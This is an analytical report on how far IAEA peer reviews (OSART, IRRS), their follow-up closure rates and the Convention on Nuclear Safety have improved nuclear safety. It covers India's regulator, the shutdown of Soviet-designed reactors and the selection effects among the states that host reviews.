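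Worker dose is the indicator most closely tied to an international programme. Since 1992 the NEA and the IAEA have jointly run a network through which plants share dose records and ways to reduce exposure. By the end of 2022 it covered 351 operating reactors. Dose fell over the same period, and the NEA lists this exchange as one cause, along with stricter rules, new technology, changes in plant design, better water chemistry and support from managers. The list does not show how much each contributed. Some of the other causes may also have spread through the network, which would make its effect larger than it appears.

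None of these studies isolates the effect of an IAEA mechanism. David and colleagues, Davis and Wolfram, and Hausman all studied American reactors, and Kan does not list IAEA missions or WANO reviews among the factors. A study that isolates the effect looks feasible, because the IAEA holds both the dates of its missions and annual performance data. A researcher could compare each plant's unplanned outages before and after a mission with those of similar plants that had missions later. The comparison would have to allow for earlier performance, or a selection effect could be mistaken for a benefit of the missions. *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 1992 draft study for the NRC by Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, found that a plant's past record was the most consistent predictor of its later scrams, equipment failures and worker dose.

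### Why a reliable plant can still be vulnerable

Fewer scrams reduce some risks. A sudden shutdown from high power puts heat and mechanical stress on equipment, and something else may break. Each scram also depends on safety systems that occasionally fail, and operators who see scrams often may start to treat them as routine. But scrams also protect the reactor, and a company could reduce their number by letting a reactor keep running through abnormal conditions. David and colleagues think this unlikely in the United States, where the NRC watched the automatic shutdown settings closely and required reports whenever safety systems had to act, but they note that it might happen in countries with weaker regulators.

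Their own data show the danger of relying on such measures. The plant with the lowest outage risk before the accident, a quarter of the average, was Three Mile Island 1, the twin of the reactor that melted down. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused frequent outages. Good performance on one measure also doesn't guarantee good performance on another. Nichols and colleagues found that different factors predicted scrams, safety-system failures and radiation exposure.

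The gap is widest for rare hazards from outside the plant, such as earthquakes and floods. Suppose a flood high enough to top a plant's sea wall occurs on average once in a thousand years. The plant then has a 97 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a flood. If it does, its scrams, availability and worker dose over those years would be the same with a wall twice as high. Raising the wall might even make these indicators worse for a year or two, if the operator had to shut the reactor during the work.

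Routine reliability also comes mostly from preventing separate faults, while a flood can cause many faults at once. If the same plant loses outside power once every ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in a hundred, independent failures would cause a total loss of power about once in 100,000 years. But if the thousand-year flood knocks out the power lines and both generators together, the flood is a hundred times more likely than independent failures to cause a total loss of power. Better maintenance that halved each generator's failure rate would reduce the overall risk by less than 1 per cent.

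Newer monitoring systems don't remove this problem. WANO's quarterly programme covered more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025 and tracks early signs of trouble such as growing maintenance backlogs (Dalton, 2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*). But such data are unlikely to reveal a weakness in the original design, because it may not affect daily operation for decades. Routine performance still matters in a severe accident, since well-trained staff and working pumps also help in a flood. But to judge whether a review protected a plant against such an accident, we'd need to know whether it led the operator to reassess the flood height, raise the wall or move a generator to higher ground.

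## How many review findings are resolved by the follow-up mission

In a follow-up mission, a team returns to the plant or regulator that hosted a review and checks what happened to each finding. This comes closer to showing whether the review changed its host than industry-wide performance data, which can't isolate the effect of a particular review. Follow-up missions are the main evidence on the third link in the chain, whether a rule or practice changes after reviewers criticize it.

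### Plant reviews and the 95 per cent figure

The IAEA bases its figure of over 95 per cent for OSART findings on an analysis of 35 follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018, and concludes that operators act promptly on reviewers' advice.

The 95 per cent figure combines two grades, "resolved" and "satisfactory progress", so only issues with "insufficient progress" count against the plant. On a follow-up visit, three to five team members interview staff, read documents and inspect the plant, then grade progress on each issue, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*. An issue graded "satisfactory progress" can still need a lot of work. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA mission says EDF needs further safety improvements* reports that a team gave this grade to some items at the French operator EDF but noted that they needed more time and work. EDF still had to finish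 improving its training and its analysis of past events.

Tihange 3, a Belgian reactor where reviewers made 14 findings in 2023, illustrates the difference between the grades. When a team returned in October 2024, the plant had resolved ten of the findings and made satisfactory progress on the other four, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Belgium* (2026). The IAEA counts both grades together, which gives a score of 100 per cent, although the plant had resolved 71 per cent of the findings.

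Many announcements count resolved findings together with those on which there was only progress. NS Energy reported that the Swiss plant Mühleberg had resolved or made satisfactory progress on every finding within 20 months. For research reactors, the IAEA's *Safety improvements found after follow-up INSARR missions (2010-2020)* reports that hosts had implemented or made significant progress on about 90 per cent of recommendations. These figures are only an upper limit on the share of problems that operators had fixed.

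Some delay is reasonable, since 18 months is a short time to rebuild a training programme. A bigger problem is that the analysis covers only plants that had a follow-up. The IAEA says that operators "generally" invite one, but an operator that had ignored the findings would have little reason to invite the reviewers back.

### Who decides that a regulator has done enough

IRRS teams mark each finding as closed or open, which seems stricter. According to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024), the British authorities first assessed their own progress and sent the team a report with supporting evidence. Seven regulators from seven countries, along with IAEA staff, then spent a week interviewing officials and asking for more evidence. The host therefore makes the case for closing a finding, and foreign colleagues accept or reject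 it. They sometimes reject it, and this team left 14 of the 43 original findings open.

These colleagues often know each other. Ramzi Jammal, of Canada's nuclear regulator, led the British follow-up and both missions to India. David Senior, from the United Kingdom, was deputy leader of the first mission to India, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to India* (2015), and Indian experts have since served on a mission to the United Kingdom. Washington feared that reviewers in this kind of arrangement would go easy on each other. We can't tell from the mission reports whether they did. A returning leader also has the advantage of knowing what the first team meant.

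A team may close a finding before the host has finished the work. The clearest examples are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to India* (2022). In 2015 reviewers recommended that India's government publish a national safety policy and a strategy for radioactive waste. Officials drafted both and submitted them for approval in August 2021. Ten months later they still hadn't been signed, but the team closed both recommendations "on the basis of progress made and confidence" that the government would soon sign them. The team counted 11 of India's 13 recommendations as closed, including these two.

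In the British case, the team closed a half-finished recommendation and issued a new one for the unfinished part. In 2019 reviewers had asked the government to change two pieces of nuclear law. Parliament passed one change in 2023, to let the regulator release old nuclear sites with restrictions on their future use. Officials expected the other, which would bring a planned underground waste repository under the licensing rules, to take another two or three years. In all, the team closed 19 of the 24 recommendations. Five stayed open and the team made four new ones, so the United Kingdom had nine outstanding after the follow-up.

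Suggestions are easier to close, because they usually ask the host only to "consider" something. The 2019 team suggested that Britain's many radiation regulators coordinate better, and noted that two of them, the Environment Agency and the Care Quality Commission, had no written agreement. The two regulators considered an agreement and decided they didn't need it. The government had meanwhile set up two new coordination groups, and the follow-up team closed the suggestion.

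Reviewers had suggested that India invite more international reviews. The follow-up team also closed this suggestion. Its evidence included India's invitation to the follow-up mission itself, 11 WANO reviews, and the Indian experts who had joined missions abroad. The team still encouraged India to invite more IAEA teams.

### Results from seven countries

The table below shows the results for seven countries. The American figures come from *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024), a paper by the NRC's executive director. The French figure comes from World Nuclear News' *IAEA commends commitments of member states*. World Nuclear News' *Spain has successfully enhanced regulatory framework, says IAEA* gives the number of findings that Spain had adequately addressed, but not how many the first team made.

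| Country | First mission | Recommendations closed | Suggestions closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2019 | 19 of 24 | 10 of 19 |
| Belgium | 2023 | 8 of 17 | 14 of 15 |
| United States | 2010 | 1 of 2 | 19 of 20 |
| India | 2015 | 11 of 13 | 20 of 21 |
| Japan | 2016 | 10 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| France | 2014 | 14 of 16 | – |
| Spain | 2018 | 12 (total unknown) | 20 (total unknown) |

Across the six complete counts of recommendations, 63 of 85 were resolved, or 74 per cent. Across the five counts of suggestions, 75 of 88 were resolved, or 85 per cent. These totals are only illustrative, because the table is not a representative sample of the roughly 150 missions the IAEA has carried out. They also depend heavily on which countries are included. Without India and France, the rate for recommendations falls to 68 per cent (38 of 56). Without the United Kingdom, the rate for suggestions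 rises to 94 per cent (65 of 69).

The IAEA warns at the front of its reports that the number of findings does not measure how good a country's system is, and that comparisons between countries "should not be attempted". For example, the American result does not show that American regulation was worse than India's. The United States closed only half of its recommendations, but it had only two. The open one was for the NRC to diagram its internal processes so that it could review its own management periodically, and Gavrilas reports that the NRC completed this in June 2018.

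The missions also differed in scope. The American one covered only operating reactors, while the British one included hospitals, waste sites and the transport of radioactive material. The hosts also had different amounts of time to resolve the findings. Belgium's follow-up came less than three years after its first mission, while India's came seven years after. Belgium's rate may therefore be low only because it invited the reviewers back sooner.

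### What a closed finding is worth

The follow-up reports are good evidence that host countries act on advice, because reviewers checked the changes on a second visit. After the first British mission, for example, the Health and Safety Executive began to require a safety assessment before allowing work with high-risk radiation sources. India's government gave its regulator more resources, and the regulator improved its inspectors' training and strengthened their powers.

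But a closure rate gives every finding the same weight. The first recommendation to the United Kingdom was to publish its safety policy in a single document. The government published a booklet in 2021, and the team closed the recommendation. In it, the government said that British law ensures that all the regulators have enough money and staff. The same team found that some regulators had cut back their oversight because they couldn't fill vacancies, so it issued a new recommendation on resources. The staff shortage clearly matters more for safety than the lack of a single policy document.

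None of the follow-up teams estimated how much acting on the findings had reduced the risk of an accident, so a host could resolve nearly all of them and still leave the most important one open.

The reports also contain some evidence of what hosts would have done without a review. In the British case, the 2019 reviewers noted that the government's own action plan already covered the missing policy document and the poor coordination between regulators. So the reviewers can't claim to have discovered either problem, although the follow-up may have kept the authorities to their plan.

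One minor change in India is easier to trace to the reviewers. In 2015 they suggested that the regulator tell other countries what it had done in response to accidents and faults abroad. The regulator added this requirement to its written procedures and showed the follow-up team several cases in which it had shared such information. The change matches the suggestion so closely that the mission probably caused it, though most of the benefit would go to other countries. Larger reforms usually have supporters at home already, so it is harder to tell what the foreign advice added.

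### Findings that need a law or money

A regulator can rewrite its own guidance but needs the government to change the law or increase its budget. In the United Kingdom, seven of the 24 recommendations concerned the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees the country's reactors. ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024) confirms that the team closed all seven. The five that stayed open concerned other regulators or the government. The British result is therefore better for reactor safety than the total suggests.

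Three of the follow-up team's four new recommendations concern regulators' resources, according to the UK government's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow up mission 2024* (2024). The team learned that the government had given regulators extra duties without extra funding, and it recommended pay reform where necessary, as World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds* reported. The government promised to report on its progress at the next IRRS mission but set no date for it.

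Belgium has a similar problem. Five of its seven reactors have shut down permanently, and its nuclear regulator, FANC, needs a new source of income. The IAEA raised FANC's funding after its 2023 mission, as did the other parties to the Convention at their review meeting that year. A 1994 law allows the state to give FANC grants, but the government has not yet worked out how. Three years later, in April 2026, FANC (2026) told the next review meeting that work on the financing model was still under way and that the IRRS follow-up team had also made a recommendation about it.

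The first three recommendations India received in 2015 were all addressed to its government, which hadn't completed any of them seven years later. Two concerned documents that were still unsigned, though the follow-up team closed those recommendations. The third concerned the regulator's legal status.

### Legal independence for India's regulator

In 2015 India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, which makes nuclear policy. So did the Department of Atomic Energy, which oversees the companies that run the reactors. The reviewers found no case in which this had compromised the board's decisions, but they saw that it could. They recommended that the government establish the board in law as an independent body, separate from anyone who might put improper pressure on it.

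Earlier proposals for a separate regulator had failed before the mission. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee also pressed for the board to have legal status, noting that Australia, Canada, France and the United States had already given it to their regulators. In 2016 the government proposed a new bill. The next year it appointed a committee to re-examine the bill, which it later withdrew. In 2020 it appointed another committee, which proposed amending the 1962 atomic energy law instead.

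When the reviewers returned in June 2022, they couldn't examine this proposal in detail because the government hadn't published it. They left the recommendation open. They were also concerned that the Department of Atomic Energy handled the board's budget and parliamentary business, and that the Atomic Energy Commission decided appeals against the board's rulings.

The government also used the 2015 mission in its defence. In a parliamentary answer reproduced in Shashi Tharoor's *Independent Nuclear Safety Authority*, the minister Jitendra Singh said the mission had acknowledged that the board was independent in practice. That was accurate, although the answer also mentioned a proposal to put this independence into law. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for India* (2023) described the existing arrangement as an "effective separation" of the regulator from the producers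 of nuclear energy. It also repeated that India had closed 11 of its 13 recommendations, but did not mention that two of the 11 were still waiting for a signature.

In December 2025, more than ten years after the first mission, the SHANTI Act replaced the 1962 law and gave the board statutory status. The central government appoints the board's members on the recommendation of a selection committee, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary*. Appeals go to the Appellate Tribunal for Electricity, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill*. This should ease the reviewers' concern about the Atomic Energy Commission. A nuclear facility that could expose people to radiation needs the board's safety authorization as well as a government licence, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*.

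The act meets the most literal part of the recommendation by giving the board a basis in law. The board's independence will depend partly on rules the government hasn't finished writing. World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* reported in August 2026 that the Department of Atomic Energy had put the drafts out for comment, so the department was still shaping the rules for the industry it oversees. An opinion article, Deccan Herald's *Nuclear power*, points out that the board has relied heavily on the same department for staff and must now show it can act independently.

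It is hard to say how much the IAEA's advice contributed. The dates suggest some influence. India asked for the follow-up mission in September 2019, and the government appointed its new committee on the board's legal status in 2020, when it was expecting a visit from the reviewers. But the act has much broader aims. It opens the nuclear industry to private companies and is meant to help raise capacity from about 9 gigawatts to 100 by 2047, as Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW* explains. A government that wanted private companies to build reactors had its own reasons to separate the regulator from the state's nuclear establishment. The mission probably helped keep the board's legal status under discussion, but the plan to bring in private companies better explains why the law changed when it did.

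## What member states say about the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and what closed the oldest Soviet-designed reactors

The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no equivalent of the follow-up missions that visit a host and check what has changed, so much of the evidence about its effects comes from the governments that belong to it. In late 2009 GAO sent an online questionnaire to the 64 parties for which the treaty was then in force, and 32 completed it. GAO also interviewed representatives of 17 parties, including eight that had not completed the questionnaire, so it heard from 40 parties in all. It published the results in April 2010.

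### What the parties told the auditors

Nearly all respondents called the Convention very or somewhat useful, both for safety in their own country and for safety worldwide. They most often credited its requirements to set up an independent regulator backed by proper laws and to write a national report every three years. More than half said the treaty had "greatly" improved communication about reactor safety. Three-quarters thought national reports had got better over the previous ten years.

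Member states also had complaints. Half said that the lack of agreed measures of progress made the Convention less useful. Half said that a shortage of resources had made it harder for them to attend review meetings, and more than three-quarters had trouble sending people to every country group because the groups meet at the same time. About two-thirds opposed letting the public observe the meetings, although most wanted the public to learn more about the results.

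The most important claim in the interviews came from officials from China and Pakistan, who told GAO that the Convention had helped lead their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. If they were right, the treaty changed national practice, the third link in the chain. But GAO did not report which laws or powers had changed, or when, so we can't tell whether the reforms were already under way. Membership alone is not enough, since India joined in 2005 but did not give its regulator a basis in law until 2025.

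Other examples were smaller. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss the costs and benefits of stricter radiation limits with state governments and licence holders. Russia and Finland were working to improve communication between their plant operators, an idea that came from contacts at review meetings.

### How far to trust the survey

The respondents were judging a process they take part in. Officials who write the national reports and attend the meetings in Vienna know the Convention best, but they also have reason to think the work is worthwhile. GAO also measured only opinions, and a regulator could sincerely find the meetings useful even if they had made no plant safer.

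Half the parties didn't answer, and those with a low opinion of the Convention may have been less likely to respond. GAO checked for this by comparing the two halves on length of membership, number of reactors, region, Soviet-designed reactors and EU membership. It called the distribution "well-balanced" but gave figures only for the parties that answered. A rough check against the membership list in the same report suggests the balance was worse than GAO implied. About two-thirds of the parties with reactors answered (19 of 29), compared with just over a third of those without (13 of 35). Seventeen of the EU's 27 members answered, but only 15 of the other 37 parties did.

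One advantage of this imbalance is that the survey covered most of the world's reactors. The parties that called the treaty useful ran 404 of the 437 reactors then operating. The nuclear states that did not answer therefore had at most 33 between them, so the survey must have covered all the largest fleets, including Russia's.

This kind of comparison cannot show what the parties that did not complete the questionnaire thought. If all of them considered the Convention useless, only about half the membership would have found it useful. That is very unlikely, because the views GAO heard in interviews were similar to the survey responses, and almost half of those interviews were with parties that had not completed the questionnaire. The survey is good evidence that governments value the Convention, but weak evidence that it made reactors safer.

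GAO recommended that the State Department press for performance metrics in national reports, and suggested WANO's indicators as a model. The department broadly agreed, but doubted that any measure would be meaningful across so many nuclear programmes or that the parties would agree on one. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) still contains no measure of plant safety, only counts of items such as questions and good practices.

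### What a review meeting can examine

According to the IAEA's summary, the parties noted at the first review meeting in 1999 that their task was not to review the safety of individual plants, and that they had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of what each country told them. They repeated both points in the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report of the 4th Review Meeting of the Contracting Parties* (2008).

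The public summaries are cautious because the parties must adopt them by consensus. In 2008 the parties agreed that the regulator in "some" countries might not be fully separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy, without naming the countries. In April 2026 they argued at length over the summary before Switzerland brokered an agreement, according to *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026) by the Swiss regulator, ENSI. One dispute concerned the reporting on Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russia occupies, and the summary notes only that some parties disagreed.

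Of the Convention's 98 parties, 11 did not attend the 2026 review meeting, 13 submitted no report and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, and Mexico is the only one of the 33 that runs one. The parties asked 5,481 written questions in total, and only 79 went unanswered. Iran's absence from the Convention is a more serious gap, because it has a power reactor. Several parties told GAO in 2010 that they had little insight into Iran's programme without it in the Convention, and an IAEA mission that year advised Iran to join.

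### Whether countries met earlier Challenges

Country groups give each state "Challenges", which are difficult issues or weaknesses that it should report on at the next meeting. They gave 164 in 2026, down from 228 in 2017. The drop could mean that nuclear programmes had improved or that reviewers had become gentler, and the parties noted that the groups judged countries differently. The 2026 summary does not give the total number of earlier Challenges that the parties had met.

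Some countries publish their individual results. The table below draws on the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026), its *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) and the equivalent report for Belgium.

| Country | Earlier Challenges closed | A change since the last meeting | Challenges for the next meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 of 1 | Regulator added the equivalent of 20 full-time staff | National strategy for nuclear skills |
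| Sweden | 2 of 2 | Regulator's staff grew from 315 to 394 in two years | National strategy for nuclear skills; enough staff to oversee both old and new reactors |
| Belgium | 2 of 3 | Earthquake risk studies completed for two reactors | Funding for the regulator; upgrades at the same two reactors |

The groups closed five of the six Challenges, which is a good result, but three countries that chose to publish are not a fair sample. The groups were also lenient in closing Challenges. Switzerland's old Challenge was a shortage of qualified staff. The group closed it because the government, regulator and industry had all taken steps, although the country still had no national strategy for keeping nuclear skills, and made that strategy the new Challenge.

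Sweden's case is similar. IRRS missions in 2012 and 2022 prompted its regulator to propose a national strategy to the government in 2022, but the government had not adopted one by April 2026. The regulator grew by a quarter in two years. However, the government wants new reactors equivalent to ten large ones by 2045, so it had its own reason to pay for more staff.

The Belgian earthquake studies are the clearest case of a Challenge affecting plants, because the plan for upgrading the two reactors included measures from the studies. But the Challenge applied only if Belgium decided to run the reactors longer, and the operator resumed preparing for that in 2023 because of an agreement with the government.

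Vietnam also claims to have dealt with most of the recommendations from the previous meeting, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms commitment to peaceful nuclear energy development*. The country said it still lacks methods for assessing safety culture and has not completed a national radiation monitoring network.

The parties were worried about staffing in 1999, 2008 and 2026. Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because experienced people retire and each generation needs training. But it means that the parties may close a Challenge and then discuss the same problem again three years later.

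### Why eight reactors closed and eleven stayed open

In 1999 GAO told Congress that the United States saw the Convention as one of its main tools for getting countries to improve their Soviet-designed reactors. Western experts worried most about two early designs, the RBMK and a pressurized-water reactor called the VVER-440/230, and considered both inherently unsafe. The RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, has no containment structure, the thick shell that serves as the last barrier to a radioactive release.

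Bulgaria, Lithuania, Slovakia and Russia became parties on 24 October 1996, the day the treaty took effect. By the end of 2009, Bulgaria had permanently shut four reactors of these two types, and Lithuania and Slovakia had shut two each. Russia was still running 11 RBMKs, and its regulators told GAO that these would keep operating for the foreseeable future. All four had the same duties under the Convention, so the treaty can't explain the difference. The European Union had made closure a condition of membership for Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia.

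The timing supports this explanation. Bulgaria shut its last two VVER-440/230s on 31 December 2006 and joined the EU the next day. Lithuania's two RBMKs ran for only 21 and 22 years. Russia retired four of its 11 RBMKs between 2018 and early 2024, each after about 45 years, and kept the other seven in service.

The comparison is imperfect because Russia had more of these reactors to replace and was never a candidate for EU membership, so we don't know how it would have responded to the same offer. But Lithuania got most of its electricity from its two RBMKs and would probably have kept them much longer if the EU had not insisted. In 2026 it reported to the review meeting for the first time as a country with no operating nuclear installations, according to its nuclear regulator, VATESI (*Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 2026).

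These shutdowns are much stronger evidence of lower risk than a high closure rate for review findings. A reactor that has shut down for good can no longer have an accident at power, although its spent fuel still needs care. But the EU's condition had more force than a nonbinding mechanism. Candidates were free to stay out of the EU, but it could refuse membership to any that didn't close these reactors.

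### The part played by Western aid

Western governments also spent heavily on making Soviet-designed reactors safer. According to GAO, the United States had spent over $770 million since Chernobyl. The EU's programme for the former Soviet states had a nuclear safety budget of about $1.9 billion from 1991 to 2006, although GAO could not establish how reliable that figure was. None of this money supported the Convention, which costs far less. For example, the United States spent about $725,000 on preparing for and attending the Convention's 2008 review meeting.

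The aid makes the Convention's own effect harder to identify. The US Department of Energy paid for physical improvements to reactors, while the NRC helped strengthen the recipients' regulators. Independent regulators were also one of the Convention's main aims, so if Ukraine's regulator improved in those years, the aid explains it at least as well as the treaty does. This objection applies less to the testimony from China and Pakistan, because GAO's tables list neither country as a recipient.

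American aid does not explain the closures. The Department of Energy provided about $180 million for Russia, which kept its RBMKs, and only $45 million for all of Central and Eastern Europe. The EU offered Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia membership and also helped them pay for decommissioning, so we can't tell whether either would have been enough alone.

Aid for upgrades can work against closure, because a government can cite the improvements as a reason to keep an old reactor running. Russia's regulators made this argument to GAO, saying all 11 RBMKs had received adequate safety upgrades. Better equipment may well have made these reactors safer, but the spending totals don't show by how much.

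### The defence that the Convention was never meant to close reactors

When GAO pointed out that the Convention does not require states to close unsafe reactors, the State Department objected that the treaty was never meant to have that authority and that each country's own regulator should decide. It added that an international body with the power to close reactors could overrule the NRC and close one in the United States. EU officials also told GAO that the Convention was never intended to make states close reactors.

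This defence describes the treaty correctly, and it would be unfair to call the Convention a failure for not using a power its members had refused to give it. But the defence leaves out Article 6, which says that a state should plan to shut down a plant it can't upgrade sufficiently. The parties drew attention to this duty at the 1999 meeting, noting that without upgrades some older plants would be much less safe than modern ones. The treaty provided for some reactors to close, but left the decision to the states that owned them.

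The review process can't show whether states carried out that duty, which would be a fairer test. Russia said its upgrades were adequate, but Western experts still considered the design dangerous, and the reviews couldn't settle the disagreement because the parties had agreed not to review individual plants.

The Convention may have had more influence through European law. In June 2009 the EU adopted a nuclear safety directive, based partly on the Convention's obligations and on IAEA safety documents, and gave member states until June 2011 to write it into national law. The Convention has no sanctions, but the EU can take a member state to court for breaching a directive.

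## Which states host reviews and publish the results

The Convention requires its parties to report on their reactors, but each government decides whether to let foreign experts into a plant or a regulator's offices. This choice can create selection effects, so it matters which states host reviews and how much control they have over what becomes public.

### Who invites the reviewers

GAO compared the number of OSART missions that countries hosted between 1983 and 2009 with their number of reactors, in some cases combining two countries. The last column below gives the IAEA's count up to May 2022.

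| Host | Reactors, about 2009 | Missions to 2009 | Missions per reactor | Missions to May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Czech Republic | 17 | 18 | 1.06 | 24 |
| France and Ukraine | 73 | 35 | 0.48 | 48 |
| Russia | 32 | 6 | 0.19 | 12 |
| Japan | 54 | 5 | 0.09 | 6 |
| United States | 104 | 6 | 0.06 | 9 |
| India | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Armenia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By 2009 France and Ukraine together had hosted about eight times as many missions per reactor as the United States. The world average was 0.35 missions per reactor. The gap has since narrowed only a little. The United States now has about 94 reactors, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026), so its nine missions are about one for every ten reactors. France has hosted about six for every ten. The ratio also rises when a country closes reactors, because past missions stay in the count.

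By 2009, Armenia and India were the only countries with working reactors that had never hosted an OSART mission. Armenia hosted one in 2011 and India in 2012, and both invited the reviewers back for a follow-up. Participation now looks almost universal, but by May 2022 India had hosted only that one mission. South Korea hosted the first OSART mission in 1983, but had none between 2007 and 2022. A team has since reviewed a reactor near the site of the 1983 mission, according to Yonhap's *IAEA urges safety upgrades at Shin-Kori 2 nuclear reactor in Busan*.

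A country may host few missions without having anything to hide. American plants already had INPO's reviews, and the United States had sent more than 100 experts on OSART missions by 2010. Reviewers may also have missed some plants in a country that has hosted many missions, because one plant can host several. The IAEA's 213 missions went to 119 plants.

Reviews of regulators have become more common. GAO counted 44 missions in 26 countries between 1992 and 2009, under IRRS and an earlier programme. IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide* puts the number between 2006 and 2016 at more than eighty, including follow-ups.

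### What the host decides

The government's request for an OSART mission names a specific plant. A company with ten plants can offer its best one, and we then learn little about the other nine. The host also has plenty of time to prepare. It meets the team leader a year before the visit, assesses itself and sends the team a package of information. Any improvements the host makes are good for safety if they last, but the reviewers may not see how the plant normally runs.

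The host agrees the scope with the IAEA, which offers 14 review areas. Ten are standard at a working plant, including training, maintenance and emergency preparedness. A detailed assessment of safety culture is optional. None of the 14 covers the plant's basic design or the hazards of its site, although the agency offers separate reviews of siting and earthquake safety. A government can therefore truthfully announce a good OSART result even if no foreign expert has examined the plant's flood defences.

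Scope varies even more in reviews of regulators. China requested a review of all its facilities and activities, according to NEI Magazine's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*, whereas the 2010 mission to the United States covered only operating reactors. A narrower review will usually produce fewer findings, which readers can mistake for evidence of sound regulation.

Hosts also decide whether to invite a follow-up. By May 2022 the IAEA had made 156 follow-up visits for its 213 OSART missions. The other 57 weren't all refusals, because follow-ups became standard only in 1989 and some recent hosts were not yet due for one. But a host that avoids a second visit drops out of the closure rate instead of lowering it. Suppose ten hosts each have the same number of findings. Eight fix 95 per cent and invite the team back, while the other two fix 20 per cent and don't. The follow-up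 reports will show a closure rate of 95 per cent, but the true rate is 80 per cent.

Finally, the host influences what the public hears. The plant and the regulator can comment on the draft report. The IAEA restricts the final version for 90 days, then lifts the restriction unless the host country objects. The team may hold a press conference at the end of its visit only if the plant asks for one, and a plant that expects praise has more reason to ask.

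### How many results become public

States' national reports for the Convention have the best publication record. The figures below come from GAO for the first four meetings and from World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017) for the other two. They cover reports on the IAEA's public website and include Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), which is also a party.

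| Review meeting | Parties that owed a report | Reports made public | Parties that published their answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 | 3 |
| 2002 | 53 | 28 | 11 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 | 6 |
| 2008 | 60 | 26 or 28 | 5 |
| 2014 | – | 37 | – |
| 2017 | 79 | 79 | – |

GAO gives two figures for the number of parties that posted a report in 2008, 26 in its text and 28 in its chart. The share of parties posting reports therefore fell from 55 per cent in 2005 to either 43 or 47 per cent in 2008. Eight parties that had posted a report in 2005 did not do so in 2008, including Japan and South Korea, which had large nuclear fleets, and Ireland and Latvia, which had no power reactors. Some countries publish on their own websites instead of the IAEA's, so more reports were public than these figures show.

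Over the same years, states became much more willing to share reports with each other. The number of reports on the Convention's members-only site rose from 22 in 2002 to 61 in 2008. Some parties told GAO that confidentiality had made their reports more comprehensive. If so, publishing them all might make them less frank.

The number of public reports rose from 37 to 79 when the IAEA began to publish every report unless the state objected. This was probably because many governments had never bothered to publish and few wanted to be seen refusing. It's unlikely that so many became more open within three years.

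Publication can still come too late to inform debate during a review. When the parties met in April 2026, only 12 of the 85 reports they had submitted were on the IAEA's public site, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's summary. The rest were due to appear 90 days after the meeting, almost eleven months after the submission deadline. The NRC completed the American report in August 2025, but it came out a month after the meeting, according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC had published each of the previous three reports in August, well before the scheduled meeting, according to NRC's *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

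OSART mission reports become public by default, like national reports, but governments have to choose to publish IRRS mission reports. The IAEA's online calendar has reports on the OSART mission to Penly in France and the IRRS mission to Latvia, but none on a follow-up at Olkiluoto 3 in Finland. A missing report may only mean that the 90-day wait before release hasn't ended. Researchers who rely on the IAEA's database of OSART results study only plants whose governments agreed both to a review and to its release.

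### How willing hosts can distort a comparison

For example, suppose that states willing to host reviews would fix 90 per cent of their safety faults without one, while unwilling states would fix 40 per cent. If a review adds 5 percentage points in either kind of state, hosts will fix 95 per cent and non-hosts 40 per cent. Comparing the two groups would suggest that reviews add 55 points, but 50 of those come from existing differences between states that chose to host and states that did not.

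In practice, both groups will contain some strong states and some weak ones. If *h* is the share of strong states among hosts and *n* is their share among non-hosts, the measured benefit is

5 + 50 × (*h* − *n*) percentage points.

If strong states make up 60 per cent of hosts and 50 per cent of non-hosts, the measured benefit is 10 points when the true benefit is 5. An imbalance that modest could easily go unnoticed.

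If instead only weak states hosted reviews, perhaps because donors or neighbours pressed them to, hosts would fix 45 per cent of their faults and non-hosts 90 per cent. Reviews would then appear to lower the repair rate by 45 percentage points, even though they raised it in every state that hosted one.

Some evidence supports this second pattern. All seven former Soviet-bloc countries that were running Soviet-designed reactors in early 2010 had hosted a review of their regulator by the end of 2009, compared with 13 of the other 22 countries with working reactors. If reactor type had made no difference, the chance of all seven being hosts would have been about 5 per cent. The IAEA also ran special expert missions to Soviet-type reactors because experts were worried about them, and its OSART table includes some of these missions for Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine.

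Western aid fits this pattern only partly. Ukraine received American safety aid and hosted 14 OSART missions. Russia also received the aid but had hosted only six missions for its 32 reactors by 2009. Armenia, another recipient, hosted two reviews of its regulator before it allowed one of its plant. Money can still affect who hosts, because the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund can pay for a mission the host would otherwise have to finance.

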